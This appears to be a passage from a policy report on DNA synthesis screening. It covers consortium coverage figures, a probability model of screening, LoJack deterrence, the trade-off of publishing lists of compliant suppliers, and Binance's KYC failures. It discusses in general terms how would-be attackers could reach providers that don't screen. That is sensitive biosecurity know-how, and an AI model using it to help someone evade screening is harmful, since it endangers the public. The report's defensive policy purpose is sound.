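Synthetic DNA is also hard to trace to its maker. After an attack, Tucker explains, a court would need proof that a specific company had supplied the sequence and a clear chain of custody from the company to the attacker. Several companies may sell the same sequence, and an attacker can copy DNA in bacteria or join pieces from different suppliers. Companies therefore have less reason to fear lawsuits or being named in the newspapers. An attack would still damage the whole industry's reputation, but a small company would bear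 little of that damage.

Competition from rivals that don't screen also gives companies a reason to spend less on screening. The industry's two largest companies proposed the cheaper standard in 2009, so even those with the most to lose from a scandal felt some pressure to cut the cost of review.

These motives suggest that large exporters that sell to drug companies and publicly funded universities will screen, and that small companies that sell short strands or cheap genes to local laboratories often will not. The survey's limited evidence is consistent with this, but cannot confirm it without interviews with small companies of this kind.

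### How many companies screen?

The most common estimate is that IGSC members account for 80 per cent of the market. The figure comes from the consortium's founding press release of November 2009, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, in which the five founders say they represent approximately 80 per cent of worldwide gene synthesis capacity. They gave no calculation and had an interest in looking important.

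The 80 per cent figure first referred to capacity, the amount of DNA a company could make, which may differ from what it sells. Within a day, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009), in European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, had described it as a share of the market, and the trade publication GEN had reported that the five companies produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. A later IGSC statement, carried by SynBioBeta, said the consortium "has grown to represent" approximately 80 per cent of capacity, but if it started at 80 per cent, it had not grown by this measure.

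Companies have entered, left and merged since 2009, and nobody outside the consortium appears to have checked the figure. EBRC treats it as the IGSC's own suggestion and notes that the true share of DNA that companies screen is unknown. The figure therefore can't be taken as the share of orders screened today.

The IGSC is small by number of companies, however. It had 23 members in 2022, equal to about 3 per cent of the more than 700 providers of synthetic DNA or RNA on a map published by IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. IBBIS estimates that over 500 of the companies on the map need to screen orders to be sure of complying with local policy.

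Both figures can be true because coverage can mean either the share of orders that companies screen or the share of companies that screen, and a few companies receive most of the orders. For example, 25 large companies might receive 80 per cent of all orders and screen them, while 675 smaller companies split the rest equally and only 75 of them screen. Coverage would then be 82 per cent of orders but only 14 per cent of companies.

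The two figures also cover different kinds of companies. The founders' claim was about genes, which only about 50 companies made to order in 2010, according to Tucker. The map includes firms that resell other companies' DNA and firms that make benchtop synthesis machines. A reseller may leave screening to its supplier, so counting it as a separate unscreened source could exaggerate the gap.

A count of companies known to screen will be lower than the number that do. Even among IGSC members, only two organisations in Kane and Parker's survey were willing to share their screening procedures in full, and some providers disclosed nothing. A small company that discloses nothing may have no checks, or it may not want to help anyone evade them. Companies that do not screen are also hard to list, since few would advertise the fact. Most companies will therefore probably have to be classed as unknown,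 which should not be read as either safe or unsafe.

### A test from the chemical industry

A voluntary consortium could go wrong if careless companies joined to benefit from the reputation of careful ones, or if members stopped trying once they had joined. Nobody has data to test whether either happens in DNA screening. But King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested for both in Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the main American chemical trade association adopted in 1989.

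The chemical companies' motives were much like those of the DNA companies. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The association therefore required every member to adopt more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to verify the results. The association could expel a member for persistent violations but had never done so.

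King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants, taken from a federal register in which factories report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

In 1990 the members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry. They then improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared companies with their own records in other years. This suggests that the code did not help, though it may not have done harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period,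 so a member could point to real progress that had little to do with membership.

The study gives only weak support to the idea that such codes attract poor performers. The association was more than a century old when it made the code compulsory for its members, so many of the heavy polluters were probably members already. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join in the following years, or that cleaner ones left. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. The evidence is stronger for the second danger, that companies can subscribe to a voluntary code for years without performing better than companies outside it.

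The IGSC has some safeguards that Responsible Care lacked. A company must pass a test before joining, which should keep out those with no working screening system. Members also make a more specific promise, to compare orders with the database, whereas a chemical company could meet a duty to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. But after the entry test the two arrangements look alike, because members assess themselves and are unlikely to be penalized.

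Outsiders know even less about DNA companies' screening than they did about chemical companies' pollution. King and Lenox could detect the chemical companies' lack of progress because federal law made factories report their emissions. No equivalent register shows how many dangerous orders a DNA company has missed. A consortium member that let its screening get worse could keep benefiting from the group's reputation until something went wrong, and perhaps afterwards if nobody traced the DNA.

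King and Lenox concluded that codes like these probably need informed outsiders who can inspect and penalise members. They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which had the backing of a government regulator and was judged highly successful in earlier research. The chemical association later moved towards outside checks. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its spokesman responded to the study by citing a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

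In 2010 the German association of DNA companies was planning annual certification for companies that followed its code, and was considering sending them fake orders containing pathogen sequences to see whether they noticed. Governments can also check companies. One provider based in Germany told Kane and Parker that the German authorities audit it regularly, sometimes without notice.

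## How much does screening protect when some providers skip it?

If one DNA company refuses a dangerous customer, that customer may buy from another. One view is that the least careful provider therefore sets the level of safety for everyone, and the others' checks are largely wasted. Another is that a dangerous customer runs some risk with every order, so screening can protect people even if many companies skip it.

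### The least careful provider

Economists usually measure a shared benefit by adding up what each person contributes, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes other rules. Under the "weakest-link" rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone benefits. If several landowners each build a stretch of sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. DNA screening follows this rule if a dangerous customer can keep trying companies until one accepts the order.

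Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted less free riding under the weakest-link rule than under the others, and found it in their experiments. A landowner who builds a low flood wall floods his own fields and can't rely on his neighbours to make up for it. A careless DNA company mostly endangers other people, so this result gives little reason to expect DNA companies to screen carefully.

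One firm's carelessness can also reduce the others' reasons to take care. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, use the example of two airlines that can check their own passengers' bags for bombs but not the bags transferred from the other airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow.

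In their numerical example, which uses unrealistically high risks, a bomb costs an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't check bags has a 20 per cent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a 10 per cent chance of passing one to the other airline. Checking costs 185. If the other airline checks its bags, checking saves an airline an expected 200, so it is worth paying for. If the other airline doesn't check, checking saves only 180, less than it costs, because one time in ten a transferred bomb causes the loss anyway.

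So each airline will check bags only if it expects the other to. It is stable for both to check or for neither to, but each airline loses 185 if both check and an expected 280 if neither does. A law could move both airlines to the better outcome, and so could an industry association whose members refused bags from airlines that didn't check them. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, later worked out the smallest group of firms that could tip all the others into protecting themselves.

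DNA companies are less likely to tip in this way. An airline can lose its own plane in an attack, while a DNA company would pay for only a small share of the damage from an epidemic, so it may gain too little from screening even if every rival screens. DNA companies also don't pass customers to one another as airlines pass bags, so a consortium has less power over outsiders. Sales could still create a tipping point, because a company that screens loses fewer customers when its competitors screen too.

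### IFP's model

IFP thinks the weakest-link view is wrong about how screening works. Screening can stop an attacker when a provider refuses the order, but it can also deter people from ordering, and it creates records and reports that help the police find them. To estimate the combined effect, IFP worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who specialises in preventing biological misuse. Their model follows a person who wants dangerous DNA through four steps and assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

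1. Before the person orders anything, fear of getting caught may put them off or the police may stop them.
2. The person gets the DNA if they identify a company that doesn't screen, choose such a company by luck, or choose a company whose screening fails.
3. If a company catches the attempt, it may report the person to the police.
4. If the police don't stop the person and they don't give up, they try again.

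In this model, screening achieves almost nothing when few companies do it, and raising the share that screen from 10 to 20 per cent makes no meaningful difference. Protection improves rapidly once that share passes 50 to 60 per cent. IFP therefore wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, though it calls this "more of a target than a threshold", since 75 per cent would be much safer than 30. It concludes that gradual voluntary progress won't provide real security and that governments need to make screening compulsory.

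Outsiders can't easily check this result, because the full model is available only on request and the published description omits the probabilities. The authors also work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that is campaigning for a mandate, and the result helps its case. But a much simpler model can show which assumptions matter.

### A simplified version

The following model uses illustrative numbers, not estimates. A buyer picks companies at random, without knowing which ones screen. Let *s* be the share of companies that screen, *e* the chance that a screening company detects the buyer's order, and *d* the chance that getting caught stops the buyer for good, because the police step in or the buyer gives up.

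Each order succeeds with probability 1 − *se*. If it fails, the buyer tries again with probability 1 − *d* and faces the same odds as before. The chance *P* that the buyer eventually succeeds is therefore

> P = (1 − se) + se(1 − d)P

which rearranges to

> P = (1 − se) / (1 − se(1 − d))

The table shows the buyer's chance of eventual success when screening companies detect 90 per cent of dangerous orders (*e* = 0.9).

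| Companies that screen | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| 20% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

The first column shows the weakest-link view, in which a refusal never stops the buyer, who keeps ordering until an order succeeds. At 80 per cent coverage this takes an average of 3.6 orders. Even universal screening fails in the end, because each company misses one dangerous order in ten. In the other columns a refusal sometimes ends the attempt, so partial coverage protects people. The two views therefore differ mainly in the value they assume for *d*.

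IFP's result looks most like the column for *d* = 0.1, where raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the buyer's chance by only about one percentage point. At *d* = 0.5 the same step lowers it by five points, which is modest but more than "almost nothing". No column has a sudden threshold. Each new screening company helps more than the one before, because a buyer who has to try again is more likely to reach another company that screens.

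Nobody has measured *d*. It may be low today, since Kane and Parker found that DNA companies rarely reported anyone to law enforcement, and a buyer who is only refused can quickly order elsewhere. If so, better reporting could matter more than wider coverage. Starting from 80 per cent coverage and *d* = 0.1, getting every remaining company to screen lowers the buyer's chance from 80 to 53 per cent. Raising *d* to 0.5 instead lowers it to 44 per cent.

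According to NTI, under the White House policy of November 2026, approved screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Sentinel Bio's staff have also begun to put more weight on reporting, which *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) calls an increasingly crucial complement to refusing orders.

Detection matters as much as coverage, because the formula depends only on their product. According to IFP, covert tests have found that some companies that claim to screen don't do it well enough. If screening companies detected only half of dangerous orders (*d* = 0.5), the buyer's chance at 80 per cent coverage would be 75 per cent instead of 44.

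The published results of IFP's model cover only gene-length DNA that customers order by mail. Up to five times as many companies make short strands as make genes. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening genes is no longer enough by itself because there are new ways to join these strands. They also warn that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further updates.

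The buyer's chance of success also depends on how they choose a company. In the invented market from the previous section, companies that screened received 82 per cent of orders but made up only 14 per cent of companies. With *e* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, a buyer who shops where ordinary customers shop would succeed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for one who picks names at random from a directory.

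Any one government can achieve only so much, because gene synthesis companies are spread across countries. IFP counts roughly 200 of them, with 33 per cent in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. If only the companies in these three places screened, and all of them did, coverage would be 69 per cent and the buyer's chance of success would be 55 per cent, again with *e* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5. If only the US and EU companies screened, coverage would be 36 per cent and the buyer's chance would be 81 per cent.

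### One company's decision

Suppose there are 100 companies of equal size, with *e* and *d* still at 0.9 and 0.5. When one more company starts screening, the buyer's chance of success falls by half a percentage point if ten others already screen, and by 1.1 points if 80 do. So a company's screening protects the public about twice as well when most of its competitors screen as when few do. If *d* is zero, it doesn't protect the public at all.

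This gives the company little extra reason to screen. In the invented example near the start of the report, screening cost the company $100,000 and saved it $25 a year in expected liability. Even if that saving tripled, it would be trivial next to the cost. A manager who cares about the public for its own sake might respond to the larger benefit, but one who looks only at profit would not.

A company that screens avoids selling to most of the dangerous buyers who come to it, even if they all go on to buy from a competitor. As more companies screen, each of those that don't becomes more likely to supply a given attacker, because refused buyers keep trying. Its chance rises from about 1.0 per cent when ten companies screen to about 1.6 per cent when 80 do. This added risk could push the last few companies to screen, but only if they expect someone to trace the DNA to them and hold them liable.

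### Hidden trackers in cars

IFP's main evidence that partial coverage can deter people comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Thieves can't tell which cars have one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied the effects of LoJack's arrival in American cities. The study used data from 57 large cities between 1981 and 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides. Five years after LoJack's introduction, only about 2 per cent of a city's cars had it.

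NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with about 60 per cent of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. In Los Angeles, LoJack signals also led police to 53 "chop shops", where criminals dismantle stolen cars to sell the parts.

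LoJack was probably not the only cause of these falls. Crime was changing quickly at the time, and the cities that got LoJack already had more car theft, about 18 thefts per 1,000 residents, against 12 across the whole sample. Ayres and Levitt's estimate is more useful because it comes from a statistical comparison between cities. They found that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one theft a year.

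A DNA company that screens receives only a small part of the benefit, as did car owners who bought LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas one more LoJack benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost, but that owners got less than a tenth of the total benefit. As a result, too few people bought one.

The analogy is awkward for IFP, though, because LoJack seems to have worked at 2 per cent coverage, while in IFP's model even 20 per cent coverage of DNA companies does almost nothing. Both can be true because car thieves steal repeatedly. According to the Notre Dame slides, if 3 per cent of cars have LoJack, a chop shop that handles 50 cars a year has a 78 per cent chance of receiving at least one car with it. For someone who needs only one order of DNA and picks a company at random, the chance of reaching one that screens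 would be that high only if 78 per cent of companies screened. If they needed three orders and picked at random each time, 40 per cent would be enough.

A LoJack signal also leads the police to the thief, while a DNA company that refuses an order often tells nobody. It's hard to know whether someone planning mass murder is easier or harder to deter than someone who steals cars for money. LoJack is good evidence that hidden protection can deter criminals even when few people have it, but we can't use it to work out how many DNA companies need to screen.

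### Public lists or secrecy?

LoJack protected even cars without it when thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, but in Mexico they could tell. From 2001, Ford installed LoJack free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without LoJack, so roughly a fifth of the drop came from thefts moving to those states.

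The size of this shift is uncertain. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier draft, estimated that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states. The shift would probably be larger for DNA, because opening another company's website is easier than stealing cars in another state.

Customers can reward DNA companies for screening only if they know which ones screen, but publishing that information also shows attackers which companies to avoid. For that reason, IFP opposes public lists of companies that screen. Yet under the November 2026 policy, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers", so they need some way to identify them. Twist Bioscience already advertises on its *Regulatory and Quality Information* page that it follows the previous US framework, and Eurofins Genomics makes a similar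 statement.

The simplified model roughly estimates the damage. Suppose 80 of 100 companies screen, *e* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, and the buyer reads the list and orders only from companies not on it.

| Screening companies on the public list | Unlisted companies | Share of unlisted companies that screen | Buyer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 44% |
| 20 | 80 | 75% | 49% |
| 60 | 40 | 50% | 71% |
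| 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

A short list does little harm, but a complete one removes all the protection that screening provides in this model. The model leaves out the possibility that a list might persuade more companies to screen. But with 60 companies listed, 15 of the 20 that don't screen would have to start screening and join the list to bring the buyer's chance back down to 44 per cent.

Kunreuther and Heal give airlines the opposite advice. They suggest that careful airlines publicly name careless ones so that passengers will avoid them, which would force them to improve. This makes sense when customers are the people in danger. But most DNA customers aren't in any special danger from a careless supplier, and the few who want to misuse DNA could use the names to find one.

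A complete list would at least put more pressure on the providers that don't screen. In the example, it raises each one's chance of supplying an attacker from about 1.6 to 5 per cent, which might persuade some of them to screen if a court could trace the DNA and make the supplier pay. But the list would put the public in more danger in the meantime.

Customers can also reward careful companies without a public list. Some car insurers gave discounts to drivers with LoJack, even though thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. Similarly, under the 2024 US framework for DNA screening, a company could either post its statement of compliance on a public website or give it only to the federally funded customer and the funding agency, according to the supplier Biosynthesis. The second option keeps the statement off the internet, but thousands of laboratories would still need it, and a company that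 has paid for screening will usually want to advertise it.

A law requiring every company in a country to screen would reduce the conflict, because buyers would no longer need a list to find a company that is supposed to screen. IFP adds that an attacker would have to assume that any company there might screen, even if some broke the law. The attacker might then try countries without such a law, much as thefts in Mexico moved to states without LoJack. IFP answers that some companies in those countries screen voluntarily, so the attacker would still be taking a risk. That risk remains only as long as those companies don't advertise that they screen.

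## What made cryptocurrency exchanges check their customers?

Most DNA companies can choose whether to screen, but cryptocurrency exchanges have long had a legal duty to check their customers. In March 2013 FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces the laws against money laundering, explained that those laws treat an exchange as a money transmitter, like a company that wires cash abroad. Binance opened in 2017 and soon became one of the largest exchanges in the world, but the law alone wasn't enough to make it check its customers. Until August 2021 it let new customers trade with only an email address, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), the settlement that ended the agency's investigation.

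### What the law requires

The US rules apply to an exchange anywhere in the world if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States. Within 90 days of opening, the exchange must have a written anti-money-laundering programme that includes procedures for verifying customers' identities, a person in charge, staff training and an independent review. It must register with FinCEN within 180 days of opening. It must also report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, normally within 30 days of noticing them.

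The other checks depend heavily on customer screening. In March 2019 a Binance contractor told the company that nobody could compare customers with a sanctions list without at least their first and last names. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of transactions, so software can often trace coins to a thief's address. But the exchange can't tell the police much if it doesn't know who owns the account that received the coins.

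### Why weak checks won customers

Some customers wanted to start trading quickly, and others wanted privacy. Several users interviewed for *Toward Understanding the Use of Centralized Exchanges for Decentralized Cryptocurrency* (2022) worried about having to give an exchange their identity card and phone numbers. They had more reason to worry than most customers, because they were trading under China's restrictions on cryptocurrency and one said that many users' bank accounts had been frozen.

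Binance also attracted people who could not get the same service legally. Americans could trade more coins on its main site than on Binance.US, the separate exchange it opened for them in 2019. Customers in Iran could trade with Americans despite US sanctions. Criminals also used Binance, and staff knew it. In February 2020 Samuel Lim, then chief compliance officer, wrote of some customers, "They are here for crime", according to a regulator's complaint that Fortune (2023) quoted.

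Traders prefer a busy exchange because they can buy and sell quickly without moving the price, so each customer Binance gained by skipping checks made it more attractive to the next. A DNA company doesn't get this benefit, since a gene is just as useful to a laboratory whether or not others buy from the same supplier. FinCEN concluded that letting people trade without know-your-customer checks helped Binance grow fast enough to become the largest exchange, and gave it an unfair advantage over competitors that paid for compliance.

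FinCEN was justifying a large penalty, and Binance neither admitted nor denied many of its findings. But Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and chief executive, had said much the same in private. In a 2019 chat he wrote that if Binance had blocked US users from the start, it would "be not [sic] as big as we are today". He added that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks* also reports that Zhao told senior managers the US market represented 20 to 30 per cent of potential revenue. When he pleaded guilty in November 2023, Zhao admitted knowing that KYC would deter some customers from using Binance, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023).

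The cost of staff and software was probably a minor consideration for Binance. Its main concern was the sales it would lose by checking customers.

### What Binance left undone

Binance opened with no controls against money laundering. It hired its first compliance chief in April 2018, wrote its first anti-money-laundering programme that July and did not train staff until June 2019. Its first audit, in March 2020, examined 31 accounts and left out every customer who had not gone through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. According to its own figures, Binance had four times as many US users who had not gone through KYC as users who had.

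Binance let customers who had not completed identity checks withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. Criminals could avoid the checks by splitting larger sums across accounts. Bestmixer, a service that hid where coins came from, moved more than $40 million through Binance this way, in withdrawals of 1.9 to 2 bitcoin. People laundering money from a 2018 hack of the Japanese exchange Zaif did the same. A senior manager called the pattern "a type of standard money laundering" and advised against closing the accounts.

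Binance filed no suspicious transaction reports with FinCEN, which found well over 100,000 transactions that Binance should have reported. Lim told colleagues that senior management's policy was never to file any. Binance took internal action against some criminals and sometimes helped the police when they asked, but the police could ask only about customers they already suspected.

Binance's largest US customers got the most help in avoiding checks. At times they paid 15 to 20 per cent of its transaction fees, and in October 2020 one of them accounted for 12 per cent of all trading on the exchange. After Binance announced in 2019 that it would block Americans, staff told these customers to send documents from a foreign subsidiary or to use a VPN, software that hides a user's location. The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023)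 from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, describes a written "VIP Handling" policy for this, which let customers who opened a "new" account keep the bonuses and withdrawal limits from their old one.

Action against other exchanges gave Binance plenty of warning. In 2017 FinCEN penalised BTC-e, another exchange that let people trade without KYC, and a contractor explained to Lim how the two were similar. In October 2020 the CFTC charged BitMEX, a large derivatives exchange. Lim wrote that this had made management "more cautious" about customers with US connections. But when a colleague asked for an exemption for one such customer, a big trading firm, Lim said he would approve it if the business team still wanted to go ahead, and he approved it the same day. The BitMEX case seems to have made Binance's managers worry more about getting caught, but not enough to give up a large customer.

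### Was the penalty larger than the gain?

In 2018 Binance's senior managers received a presentation suggesting that a separate US company could attract regulators' attention and "accept nominal fines" while the main exchange carried on. The managers rejected the proposal in writing, though FinCEN argues that they later largely followed it. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.32 billion, made up of a $2.51 billion forfeiture and a $1.81 billion criminal fine.

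Together, the agencies announced much larger sums. The IRS reported that FinCEN's penalty was $3.4 billion and that the Treasury's sanctions office added $968 million. The CFTC imposed $2.7 billion, half as a penalty and half as the return of fees, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Binance and Founder Changpeng Zhao Plead Guilty*. But these sums overlap because the agencies gave Binance credit for payments it made to the others. FinCEN itself, for example, collected only $780 million.

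Binance made over $1.6 billion in profit from US users between August 2017 and October 2022. The total penalty was $4.32 billion, 2.7 times that amount. If Binance had expected a penalty of this size, breaking the law would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below about 37 per cent ($1.6 billion ÷ $4.32 billion).

But this probably understates what Binance gained, because US customers also made the exchange more attractive to everyone else. If the resulting growth was worth another $3 billion, Binance would have gained more than it lost even if punishment had been certain. The penalty also looks smaller compared with the whole business. Customers traded over $9.5 trillion on Binance in 2021, so an average fee of 4.5 cents per $100 would have covered the penalty in one year.

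FinCEN could fine Binance far more for unreported transactions than for its other violations. It could charge up to $9,966 for each day Binance failed to register and $67,544 for each day it lacked an effective programme. Over the period of the violations, these fines add up to about $163 million, roughly a tenth of Binance's profit from US users. But each unreported transaction could also bring a fine of at least $67,544, so 100,000 of them could cost $6.8 billion. FinCEN didn't publish the calculation behind its $3.4 billion penalty, but it could not have reached that sum with the daily fines alone. Fining exchanges for every missed report is a strong deterrent, but it also gives them a reason to report too much.

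Binance also had to accept outside monitors, for three years under its agreement with the Justice Department and five under its agreement with FinCEN. FinCEN chooses its monitor from candidates Binance proposes, and Binance pays. Each year Binance must check whether its 35 most profitable customers, and any others FinCEN identifies, have US connections. It had to hire a consultant to review five years of past transactions for any it should have reported. The DNA companies' consortium, by contrast, tests a member's screening once, when the member joins.

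Zhao resigned, and a judge later sentenced him to four months in prison. The threat of prison may influence an executive more than a fine the company pays, especially if the company's growth has already made the executive rich.

### What happened to trading when exchanges introduced KYC?

The evidence on how many customers exchanges lose by checking identities is weak. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018) examined ShapeShift, a service that swaps one cryptocurrency for another. Its daily transactions fell after it introduced know-your-customer (KYC) checks, while the price of bitcoin stayed largely steady for several months, which suggests that some users left because of the checks. But the study did not compare ShapeShift with similar services that had no KYC, so it can't show how many left for that reason.

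KuCoin had over 27 million users and was the eighth-largest exchange by trading volume when it announced compulsory know-your-customer (KYC) checks in 2023, according to The Block's *Crypto exchange KuCoin is introducing mandatory KYC for all users*. Invezz (2025) reports that KuCoin's bitcoin holdings fell 78 per cent, from 18,300 in June 2023 to 4,100 in April 2025, and attributes this to customers leaving over the checks.

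That conclusion is too strong. Bitcoin's price roughly tripled over the same period, so if KuCoin's customers had kept the same dollar value in bitcoin, the number of coins would have fallen by about two-thirds anyway. US prosecutors also charged KuCoin in March 2024, which gave customers another reason to withdraw. An exchange's bitcoin reserves also do not measure how much people trade on it.

Binance's experience suggests that a large exchange can introduce know-your-customer (KYC) checks without losing market share. It handled about half of all spot trading (buying and selling coins for immediate delivery) on centralised exchanges in 2021 and about 60 per cent in 2022. The value of its spot trading fell from over $9.5 trillion to $5.2 trillion, but the whole market was shrinking. Binance also stopped charging fees on many bitcoin trades in July 2022, which probably helped its market share.

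The checks also began gradually. Binance announced compulsory KYC in August 2021 and said that from October, existing customers who had not verified their identity would only be able to withdraw money. But it let them keep trading until May 2022, and by February 2022 it had verified only about 30 to 40 per cent of its customers. The delay probably helped Binance keep more customers, but it also gave the criminals among them more time to use the exchange.

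Some customers avoided the new checks by trading on Binance through brokers. Binance let these brokers open accounts and trade for their own clients, whom it did not identify. One US-based trading firm changed its registration three times, then moved to such a broker, which offered to do the KYC itself. About 100 of these brokers remained in November 2022, including some that advertised "simplified KYC" and a Russian one that asked users only for an email address.

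Other customers probably moved to smaller exchanges, though the volume data are too poor to track them. *Crypto Currency Regulation and Law Enforcement Perspectives* (2021) repeats an estimate that 59 per cent of volume went to "high-risk" exchanges known for lax checks. These exchanges received 24 per cent of the volume leaving US exchanges and 69 per cent of that leaving Russian ones. The figures cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether KYC drove customers there.

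*Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) found that the five exchanges with a New York licence handled only 0.8 per cent of reported trading. Unregulated exchanges inflated their figures with wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make an exchange look busy. Even if 70 per cent of the other exchanges' reported trading was fake, the licensed exchanges' share would rise only to 2.6 per cent. These figures don't measure how much trading involved KYC, because many exchanges without a New York licence still checked some customers. The study also observes that many investors don't choose an exchange mainly by its regulatory status, especially once they have started trading on one. If so, KYC may drive fewer customers away from a well-established exchange than from a new one.

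### Banks, licences and large clients

An exchange also has reasons besides fines to check its customers. It relies on banks and payment companies to handle ordinary money, and they have their own duties to prevent money laundering.

Binance was much stricter with ordinary money than with cryptocurrency. Customers without KYC could withdraw only $300 a day in ordinary money, while their limit for cryptocurrency was sometimes more than 400 times higher. The first audit also covered only accounts connected to ordinary money. The documents don't explain why, but Binance may have wanted to satisfy its banks and other partners without applying the same checks to the rest of its business.

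Business partners sometimes tested the checks themselves. In April 2020 a company that Binance wanted to work with reported that its compliance staff had opened an account using an Iranian address and an Iranian internet connection. Despite this warning, trades between Americans and people in Iran continued until at least May 2022 and totalled over $898 million. A partner can refuse to deal with an exchange, but an exchange that earns most of its money from trades between cryptocurrencies may decide it does not need that partner.

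Binance wanted licences because they give an exchange access to whole countries. According to PYMNTS, it also argued that compliance would bring in more customers because most people felt more comfortable with a licensed exchange. This may be true, but Binance had not acted on it when it was growing fastest.

Large clients did little to encourage stricter checks. AstraZeneca required its DNA suppliers to screen, but the big US trading firms on Binance cared more about keeping their access, and some gave the exchange foreign documents to avoid its restrictions. The firms that mattered most to Binance in these years did not insist on a licensed exchange, though a bank or investment fund with strict compliance rules might.

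The timing suggests that investigations did more than commercial incentives to change Binance. It announced compulsory KYC ten days after BitMEX settled with FinCEN and the CFTC. According to FinCEN, Binance made its most significant changes only after regulators began investigating it. Some came during its own settlement talks, when it agreed to end anonymous broker accounts and stop trading in monero, a cryptocurrency designed to prevent tracing. Binance was also seeking licences at the time, so the two motives are hard to separate completely. But investigators could examine the whole exchange, while a bank usually saw only the part that used its services.

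### Do companies with a duty to check really do it?

Binance is an extreme case, but other exchanges also had serious gaps. At the American exchange Bittrex, two employees reviewed transactions without any software to help for most of the period that US authorities examined, according to the law firm King & Spalding's review, *AML Enforcement in 2023 No 'Grey Zones' for Cryptocurrency Providers* (2024). Coinbase, which had a New York licence, settled with the state's financial regulator in January 2023 over its compliance.

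Enforcement cases cover only firms that got caught, so they can't show how common these failures are. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured this better in *Global Shell Games* (2014) by testing firms that set up companies for customers. Under international standards, these firms should identify each company's real owner. Criminals value companies with hidden owners because such companies can open bank accounts and move money without revealing who controls them.

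The researchers posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 randomly varied emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Some customers appeared to be ordinary consultants, while others showed signs of links to corruption or terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the legal penalties, and others offered extra money for confidentiality.

Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents. Mentioning the rules or penalties did not make firms more likely to comply, but offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had long pressed the havens to improve.

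The experiment shows that many firms with a duty to check customers don't behave as if they expect to get caught. However, some firms that replied to the emails might have asked for documents before completing a sale, and some that didn't reply may have been screening out suspicious customers. Mentioning a penalty in an email also doesn't make the penalty more likely, so the experiment can't show that real enforcement is useless.

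The same researchers later ran an experiment on banks, which regulators supervise much more closely. They approached banks on behalf of companies with different levels of risk, and found that the banks took little account of that risk. So even providers that usually carry out the required checks may not focus them on the most dangerous customers.

### Has the threat of punishment weakened?

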